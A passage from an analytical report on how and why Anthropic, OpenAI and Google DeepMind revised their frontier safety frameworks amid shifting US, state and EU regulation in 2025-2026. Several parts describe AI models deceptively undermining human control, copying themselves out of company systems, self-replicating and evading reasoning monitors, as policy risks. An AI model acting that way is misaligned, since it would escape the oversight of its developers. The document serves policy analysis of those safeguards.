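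Later events partly support both sides. California and New York passed laws requiring frameworks, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Some people who were just as worried about AI opposed the policies. *Taking control* (2023) rejects them as inadequate to prevent human extinction, because nobody would enforce them, companies could break them out of concern about competitors, and they leave companies in charge of a danger to everyone. METR revised its page on October 26, 2023, after readers worried that it might seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. METR wrote in the revision that it did not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future."

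The approach took up a large part of the safety community's effort. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic estimated that about 60 percent of the community's talent and funding had moved to plans built on capability tests and commitments, though another participant thought he was overstating it. The number of people working on the idea helps explain how it reached the companies. But companies also heard other demands in 2023, including calls for an immediate halt, and they adopted one that required little of them at the time. Advocates may have supplied the idea while the companies' interests determined which advocates they listened to.

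The advocates who worked with companies wanted law to follow. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for if-then commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. In 2024 Karnofsky sketched a schedule in which companies would experiment for a year or two before formal standards and outside audits took hold, with regulation possibly following soon after. The advocacy and regulatory explanations can therefore both be true. A safety researcher could have persuaded a company to adopt a framework partly by arguing that regulation was coming.

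Advocates may also have influenced the governments. METR's page mentions a UK minister and a California state senator who had discussed responsible scaling, though METR did not claim to have persuaded either. If the idea reached British officials before they asked companies for their policies, the request was partly the advocates' work, and a company that answered it was responding to both the government and the advocates.

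### Whether advocates needed governments

A skeptic can accept all of this and still argue that advocates succeed only when governments are paying attention. Researchers had warned about dangerous AI for years before any company published such a framework. Then three companies each published one within eight months, during a period with two international summits and an executive order.

The timing has another possible explanation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and led governments, companies and the public to expect very capable AI much sooner. That could have made companies more willing to listen to safety researchers even if governments had done nothing.

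Supporters of the advocacy explanation can also point out that government attention did not always produce a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the framework they promised. This suggests that a government request isn't enough when nobody influential inside the company wants a framework. But the Seoul commitments carried no penalty, so they are weak evidence of what a credible threat of law would have done.

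Anthropic's case is a better reply to the skeptic, because the company promised more than governments were asking for, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted to satisfy officials. Its 2023 policy implied that it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Neither the White House promises of that July nor the later executive order contained anything similar.

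This reply works for Anthropic but less well for the other two developers, which published their frameworks after governments had begun asking for them. No large developer is known to have written its first framework while governments were ignoring AI, so it is unknown whether advocates would have succeeded without government attention.

### What advocacy predicts for 2025

If advocates caused the frameworks, the people who believe in the frameworks are most likely to sustain them. Karnofsky writes that most of the policies' impact depends on companies having some staff who take them seriously. By May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8 percent of its employees were working on security-related tasks and that its policy helped them set priorities. One critic in the LessWrong discussion recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Staff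 like these would resist changes to the policies regardless of who was president.

The most basic prediction is therefore that frameworks persist without federal pressure. Their survival alone is weak evidence for the advocacy explanation, because pre-emption theory also expects companies to keep the least burdensome parts. The evidence favors the advocacy explanation only if the more burdensome clauses survive too.

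The advocacy explanation also predicts that companies revise their frameworks because of technical lessons. Any company can claim to have learned a lesson, so the claim is more credible if someone recorded the lesson before the revision. In May 2024 Anthropic said that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last where research questions remained open. If it later replaced a detailed rule with a more general one for this reason, that reason would predate the 2024 election. Lessons deserve less trust if the company first mentions them on the day of the revision, or if they all save it money.

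If the advocacy explanation is right, frameworks should also be stricter where safety staff have more influence. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. Anthropic hired Karnofsky full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. OpenAI should therefore have loosened its framework more than Anthropic did. The regulatory explanation predicts a smaller difference, since the same U.S. government was easing its pressure on both.

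Finally, the advocacy explanation predicts that a company will loosen its framework when its advocates lose influence or change their minds. An influential advocate can favor a less strict framework. Karnofsky, for example, began pushing in February 2025 for the less rigid policy that Anthropic adopted a year later. Supporters of the explanation could cite a change of mind to excuse almost any loosening, so a change should count only if an advocate had explained it in public, or at least if it can be dated to before the revision.

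| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks persist without federal pressure | Expensive clauses survive, including some that no law requires | Companies cut expensive clauses soon after the election or the revocation |
| Companies revise because of technical lessons | Someone recorded the lesson earlier, and some lessons lead to stricter rules | The reason first appears with the revision, and every change saves money |
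| Strictness follows the influence of safety staff | Companies that lost senior safety staff loosen more than the others | All three companies loosen alike |
| Loosening follows a loss of influence or a change of mind | Resignations or changes of view come before the revision | A company loosens its rules over the objections of advocates who are still in charge of them |

Competitor clauses need careful interpretation because the advocates proposed one themselves. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer could let itself continue if others were rushing ahead, but only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. A competitor clause with conditions like these fits the advocacy explanation, while one that lets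 a company quietly match its rivals fits the regulatory explanation better.

The hardest case to interpret is a company that loosens its framework because regulation has become less likely. The regulatory explanation predicts this, but a sincere safety advocate might do the same. One defender of Anthropic's revision wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the original plan had depended heavily on the policies becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. If so, an advocate could reasonably give up a promise to pause and ask the company for something else, such as detailed public reports on risk or reviews by outside experts. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would have less reason to accept new ones.

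## Whether government pressure eased in 2025

Both explanations predict what companies would do once government pressure fell, so it matters whether it did. Pressure from Washington fell after the November 2024 election and stayed low until the spring of 2026, although revoking Executive Order 14110 ended fewer legal duties than one might expect. Meanwhile, the EU and several U.S. states were writing rules that require safety frameworks, but they finished most of those rules only after developers had revised their frameworks in spring 2025.

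### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda that he revoked in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also told two of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

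Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the government's policy, gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies that couldn't finish this immediately had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed until they could.

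This released AI developers from very little. The Commerce Department had only once demanded the reports that Biden's order called for. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop the most powerful models.

The proposed rule would have turned the survey into a quarterly requirement to report what companies had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven consecutive reports with nothing new in them. The department took comments until October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the election, and no final rule appears to have followed. When Trump revoked the order, the only report developers had been made to file under it was a year old.

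The government also kept its legal authority for the survey, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Congress had extended the act through September 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The administration could therefore have sent companies another survey in 2025 without a new law.

Still, the regulatory explanation depends mostly on what companies expect, and their expectations changed. The law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that Trump's team had signaled the revocation for months and that it was now unclear what would happen to many projects under the order. Another law firm, King & Spalding, told developers in *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* to expect fewer federal requirements for reporting, documentation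 and compliance.

International pressure weakened too. The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The British and American AI safety institutes also dropped the word from their names. But the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept its agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Those agreements were voluntary, so the companies were already free to leave them before the revocation.

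### The campaign against state laws

The administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfered with its work. The plan also called for research on controlling AI and for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. CSIS found few concrete details on how the administration would do any of this.

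Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For those six weeks, a company could reasonably have believed that no American government would regulate frontier models for a decade. None of the three developers published a revision during that time. After the lopsided vote, companies had reason to think that state laws would probably survive, even under a deregulatory president.

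Trump tried again to limit state AI laws with Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard that would override state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

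None of these measures was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on their own. The campaign may still have discouraged some states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. California and New York kept their laws on frontier models.

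### The rules that came instead

The EU published the final version of its Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it explains are mandatory. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these duties cover any company that offers a model in the EU trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the EU's AI Office exempts it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must prove its compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

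Signatories must keep a safety framework that states whom they intend to stop from stealing their models. The list must cover at least outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to each new frontier model, ideally for at least twenty business days, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

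The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such requirement. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their model weights. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.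 About every three months they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 largely leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework, so Gallagher's point about enforceable promises applies. California's growing pressure pushed developers to keep their frameworks, but not necessarily to keep them strict.

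The fines also suggest that companies have more reason to worry about the EU than about California. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

It isn't entirely clear which developers California's law covers. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, all made by OpenAI or xAI. Kodama and Chen say the law also covers Google and Anthropic. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so outside estimates probably miss some models.

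New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act closely resembles SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators removed provisions from an early version that required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers.

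Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making third-party audits mandatory, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one. The bill otherwise follows California's law, including its 15-day and 24-hour deadlines. It was waiting for the governor's signature at the end of May 2026, and CSIS counts it among the approved laws.

CSIS describes a "coevolution" of EU and American state rules, in which the same companies, researchers and civil society groups worked on all of the texts at about the same time. It does not think the EU exported its rules to the states. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical safeguards for the EU Code. State bills that resembled what companies already did became law, and stricter ones mostly failed. This makes the regulatory explanation harder to test, because a framework that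 matches a law may be the model that lawmakers copied.

### The calendar

The table puts the main government events beside the developers' revisions, leaving out months in which neither changed much.

| Month | Washington | U.S. states | EU and summits | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Trump wins the election | | First draft of the EU Code | |
| Dec 2024 | | | Second draft | |
| Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 (20th) and replaces it (23rd) | | | |
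| Feb 2025 | | | Paris summit (10th–11th) | FSF 2.0 (4th) |
| Mar 2025 | | | Third draft (11th) | RSP 2.1 (31st) |
| Apr 2025 | | | | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15th) |
| May 2025 | House passes a moratorium on state AI laws (22nd) | | | RSP 2.2 (14th) |
| Jun 2025 | | New York legislature passes RAISE | | |
| Jul 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium (1st); AI Action Plan | | Final EU Code (10th) | |
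| Aug 2025 | | | EU duties begin | |
| Sep 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 (29th) | | FSF 3.0 (22nd) |
| Dec 2025 | Order 14365 against state laws (11th) | Hochul signs RAISE | | |
| Jan 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect (1st) | | |
| Feb 2026 | Defense Department calls Anthropic a supply chain risk | | AI summit in India | RSP 3.0 (24th) |
| Mar 2026 | White House asks Congress to override state laws (20th) | | | |
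| Apr–May 2026 | White House considers reviewing models before release | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | | RSP 3.1 to 3.3; OpenAI's compliance document |
| Jun 2026 | Voluntary review order (2nd); limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models (12th) | | | |
| Jul 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act (23rd) | | | RSP 3.4 (8th) |
| Aug 2026 | | | EU enforcement begins | OpenAI says it is rewriting its framework |
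| Sep 2026 | White House accord (29th) | | | |
| Nov 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress (3rd) | Democrats gain six governorships | | |

All four revisions from February to May 2025 came when the federal government was asking nothing of developers and the newer rules were unfinished. OpenAI and Anthropic could read the third draft of the EU Code in April, but they couldn't know which parts would survive. Companies were still arguing that its requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, and the final version kept the requirement with exceptions. SB 53 was even less settled. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluations in July and removed them before the bill passed.

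The French summit is another possible reason for Google DeepMind's February revision. The summit was the deadline for the Seoul pledge, and Google DeepMind published version 2.0 six days before it opened. The company already had a framework, so it didn't need a new one to keep the pledge, but it may have timed the revision for the summit.

By contrast, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 in September 2025, ten weeks after the EU Code was final and seven weeks after the duties began. This was the first revision by any of the three developers that could have responded to a finished law on frameworks. Newsom signed SB 53 a week later, so the California bill could also have influenced it.

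When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, the federal government still showed little interest in regulating frontier models, but SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks and EU enforcement was about five months away.

### Washington's return in 2026

The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order requiring future models with major security implications to be "proven safe" before release.

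Trump was due to sign an order in late May, just before Memorial Day. CIO Dive reports that he called it off on the day of the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, although the review it proposed was voluntary. He signed an order on June 2. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework for cooperation between agencies and developers before a model's wider release. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give officials and trusted partners early access to find and fix vulnerabilities. Lawfare called the provision "conspicuously hands-off." CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

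The government treated Anthropic much more harshly. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On June 12 the government blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval, even though cooperation is nominally voluntary under the June order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures and court review.

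These actions make government pressure harder to measure. In February the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on how its model could be used, and in June other officials limited who could use it. A company that wanted to please the federal government in 2026 would not necessarily have made its framework stricter.

Legislation also became more likely. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency,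 outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one.

In September the administration returned to voluntary promises. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee but has no legal force (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Investigations were more of a threat to the companies. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and on September 30 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry.

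The midterm elections on November 3 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks the many investigations that incoming committee chairs have promised, including into AI companies. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

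By early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a bill requiring published safety protocols and incident reports. He objects to the three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### Which versions the period can test

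The regulatory explanation is easiest to test in the version that credits Executive Order 14110, because Trump revoked the order on a known date. But the order had done little to the companies by then, so frameworks that survived the revocation would be weak evidence either way. Cuts in spring 2025 to exactly what the order had covered would be stronger evidence that it had shaped the frameworks.

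The version that credits the threat of federal legislation can be tested over a longer period, because that threat was low from the election until about April 2026, when Mythos changed attitudes in Washington. After September 2025, though, the results are harder to interpret, because a company might have kept a framework because of California's law that it would otherwise have dropped. That leaves the four revisions of spring 2025. Google DeepMind's may have followed the summit's timetable, and Anthropic's May revision amended a footnote, so the test depends mostly on Anthropic's version 2.1 and OpenAI's version 2.

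Two revisions can still be useful evidence. The earlier example, which used invented numbers, assumed an even chance that pressure had sustained a company's framework. On that assumption, one company's loosening was 2.5 times as likely under the regulatory explanation as under the advocacy one. If two companies loosened independently, the ratio would be about six (2.5 × 2.5). But OpenAI published its revision only fifteen days after Anthropic's and said it had borrowed from Anthropic's policy. If OpenAI simply followed Anthropic, the ratio stays near 2.5.

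European pressure grew throughout 2025 and US state pressure grew from July, so nobody can test the version of the regulation explanation that counts pressure from any jurisdiction by looking at what happened when pressure fell. That version also predicts that frameworks would move toward the EU Code. Since lawmakers borrowed from the frameworks, a revision supports this prediction only if it adds something the EU required and the company had previously left out. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is the main candidate from 2025 because it added harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU Code covers and the American laws don't.

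The renewed federal interest in 2026 doesn't clearly test whether government pressure leads companies to tighten their frameworks. Mythos and later the Hugging Face breach prompted that interest, and both also gave the companies their own reasons to tighten.

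## What the three developers tightened and loosened in 2025

Developers rarely admit to loosening a framework. A company can relax one clause, tighten the next and call the result an improvement, so comparing old and new texts requires a rule set in advance. A change loosens a framework if it allows something the old text forbade, and tightens it if it forbids something the old text allowed, such as skipping a step that is now compulsory. The direction is unclear if a change does both or neither.

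The rule is crude. It counts dropping a yearly drill the same as dropping a commitment to halt development. It ignores recommendations and aims, because a company that disregards them breaks no promise. It also favors companies that promised little at the start, since almost anything they add counts as tightening.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI changed more clauses than the other two developers combined, all in one document in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

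The old limit was less strict than that suggests. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards, and the Medium limit applied only to the score with safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored High without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its score to Medium, and it suggested that releasing the model only to trusted parties might be enough.

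Version 2 changed how OpenAI decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, staff would rerun the same tests on the protected model. If a model could explain how to make a pathogen and OpenAI trained it to refuse, the refusals would lower its score on the second run, but the lower score would be little evidence of what a determined user could still get out of it. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. Staff must instead list the ways serious harm could happen, match safeguards to each one, and choose in advance how to measure how well each safeguard works. For refusals, the measure could be how much effort testers need to get around them.

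This change is unclear under the rule because it tightens one requirement and loosens others. OpenAI can no longer release a High model just because it did badly on a second round of tests, but it can now release a model that still answers some dangerous requests, as long as monitoring would catch the user in time. OpenAI also gave up a fixed limit on the risk it would accept at release. For biological weapons, that limit was Medium, which meant that a model could help existing experts create a known threat, but not people with only basic training. Version 2 instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as judged by the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI wrote that it had dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part in its work, although Medium had been its ceiling for release.

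OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development of Critical models but reworded it, and neither wording is clearly stricter. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so it could still rewrite the commitment before it applied.

Fewer models now count as Critical, though. The beta rated a model Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with little instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself, such as finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computation. Of these abilities, OpenAI tracks only self-improvement in version 2. A model is now Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several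 months in a row.

A model that could automate research at the level of an ordinary scientist would therefore have been Critical in 2023 but might not be now. The speed test, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator, would also give a late warning. In OpenAI's example, the faster pace is four weeks per generation, so three months of it would produce about three new generations before OpenAI could be sure a model had met the test. At the High level, OpenAI's guidelines specific to self-improvement require only security controls, whereas the beta barred the release of any model whose autonomy was still High after safeguards.

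OpenAI moved self-replication to a new list of "research categories," dangers it studies but has set no thresholds for, because it did not yet understand well enough how the harm would come about. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, explaining that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the danger without access to classified information. Under the rule, both moves loosen the framework, because a model with these abilities no longer triggers a ban on release or development.

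OpenAI's explanation for nuclear weapons is more credible than most because part of it was already in the 2023 beta, almost a year before the 2024 election. OpenAI wrote there that help for people with basic training was especially worrying for biological and chemical weapons, whose materials are easier to get. It still plans to keep its models from helping to build nuclear weapons, and to consult the U.S. government on how to assess the risk.

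Under OpenAI's beta framework, a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI now reserves Critical for models that help experts invent a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a weapon without people. A model that helps untrained people make a known weapon is therefore High, which calls for safeguards before release but no halt. A model was also High under the beta if it helped an expert create any new threat. A model that only helped experts create weaker new threats would now cross neither threshold.

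But OpenAI also specified that it would compare every model with the tools of 2021, whereas the beta had left the point of comparison open. This keeps the threshold from rising as chatbots improve. Otherwise, each new model could add a little help without any of them ever crossing it.

OpenAI lowered its threshold for rating a model's cyberattack capabilities Critical. Previously, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects," which perhaps no model could ever do. Now it only has to be able to do so in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before using a model with High cyber capabilities widely inside the company.

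OpenAI also made its security rules firmer. In the beta, it promised stronger protection for the weights of High models and listed measures this "might require." Version 2 lists practices that OpenAI will require, including strict access limits, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular outside audits. These measures cost money and slow researchers down, and no American law required them.

### What OpenAI stopped promising to test

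Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a narrow set of examples. In the beta framework, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had deliberately trained for each kind of misuse. Such tests matter because a model that seems unable to help with a laboratory problem might do much better after someone trains it on a few thousand similar problems.

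Adler was largely right about the text. For a model whose weights stay inside the company, version 2 requires testers to use a variant that almost never refuses and the best available tools. It gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases the weights. Letting customers fine-tune a model can still trigger a new review. But a thief who stole the weights could also fine-tune them, and OpenAI no longer promises to find out in advance how capable the model would then be. Adler still said he was glad to see the framework updated, and pointed out that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to update it.

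The beta also committed OpenAI to testing before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, more than doubled. Version 2 requires automated tests before every covered release, but tests during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify them. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning now let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. That is a sensible reason to automate tests, but it does not explain why tests during training became optional.

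OpenAI dropped its promises to have independent third parties audit its test results, to continue giving governments access to models around their release, and to hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year. It now works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and if testing is feasible. It replaced the drills with continuous attempts to break its safeguards. The audit promise was already weak, because the Safety Advisory Group could set the schedule. Dropping the promise of government access mattered less than it seems, because OpenAI kept its voluntary testing agreement with CAISI.

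OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the new framework. It included the end of the drills but not the end of the promised audits or of government access. It described the testing change as more detail about how it draws out a model's abilities, without mentioning that fine-tuning had become optional. OpenAI may have left these out to avoid criticism for loosening its rules, but it also left out the stricter cyber threshold, which it had reason to advertise, so the list may simply be incomplete.

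OpenAI also loosened the framework by dropping persuasion as a tracked danger and adding a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, credited the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. It did not cite any change in government policy. But OpenAI gave most of these reasons for the first time with the revision, and a company that was loosening its rules because the US government had lost interest would be unlikely to say so.

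OpenAI can also loosen Version 2 without changing its text, by choosing which models to cover. Around the time it published the new version, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, criticized companies for using such definitions to avoid publishing safety tests.

### Google DeepMind's versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1

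Google DeepMind, by contrast, tightened its framework, but it started from a vaguer one that had not tied specific safeguards to its capability levels. In version 2.0, released in February 2025, it promised that when a model reached a threshold for misuse, it would make the model generally available only after a corporate body had approved a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It did not define how strong the case had to be.

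It also attached a security level to each misuse threshold, using a scale from the research organization RAND that runs from 1 to 5 according to how capable an attacker the developer can keep out. The level was 2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, 3 for models that could double the pace of AI progress, and 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind set the level low for weapons because it judged that the people most likely to misuse the model have few resources and probably could not steal it.

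Google DeepMind presented these levels only as recommendations to the whole field, and wrote that they would be of limited use unless everyone followed them. It also reserved the right to adjust them, for example if other widely available models had the same abilities and had not contributed to serious harm. Because a recommendation doesn't forbid anything, the change is unclear under the rule, even though it told the public much more about what Google DeepMind considered adequate.

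The same is true of a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind defined two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that the company cannot rule out serious interference. Google DeepMind proposed using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, monitoring no longer works, and the company said only that it was researching what to do. The idea comes from safety research and had little to do with what the White House had asked for, which suggests that researchers influenced the framework's contents.

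Google DeepMind also wrote that it aimed to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It published this two weeks after the U.S. government revoked the order that had required companies to report to it. A company that had only been complying with the order would have had little reason to add this aim, although the aim is not a binding commitment.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had until then reviewed safety cases before external launches. It now extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such a model can do harm before the company sells it, because staff might let it write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and a misaligned model could interfere with that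 work. The new reviews tighten the framework and could delay the company's own research.

California's legislature had recently passed SB 53, which similarly requires a developer's framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The governor had not yet signed the bill, so Google DeepMind did not have to do this, but it may have been preparing for the law. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

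One change in version 3.0 could have loosened the framework. Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Sharper definitions may exclude models that the older ones covered. They add that the company continues to apply safeguards before models reach the thresholds, but this describes its practice and doesn't add a new rule.

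Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, without a press release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis from the research group GovAI, identifies two main changes, both of which tighten the framework. One adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for "significant" harm, below the existing ones for "severe" harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind assesses it and applies safeguards in proportion to the danger. The older alert thresholds only warn that a model may be approaching a severe danger, whereas the new levels cover smaller dangers that need their own response.

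Google DeepMind set two of these levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changes only one word of the existing threshold, replacing "severe" with "significant," and the framework does not define the boundary between the two. The second level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that they might undermine human control. The GovAI analysis calls this the most important level to get right but criticizes its definition as vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

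The other main change is a higher security standard for misuse, which Google DeepMind calls Security Level 2+. It adds measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must at least plan to stop both groups, and Google DeepMind's earlier standard had no special provision for them. The change came less than four months before the European Commission was due to begin enforcement, and it is the clearest case of a framework moving toward European law.

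Even so, outsiders have little power to hold Google DeepMind to its rules. The company can consult external parties "as needed," but does not specify when it would do so or what they would see. It added a governance section that mentions escalation procedures without identifying who can block a release. Version 2.0 at least named the councils that might approve the company's response plans.

### Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2

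Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. In early 2025, all its models met ASL-2, a baseline meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 has a release standard, which aims to prevent determined users from getting dangerous help, and a security standard, which protects model weights from most thieves. Anthropic made two small revisions that spring, just before it had to apply ASL-3 for the first time.

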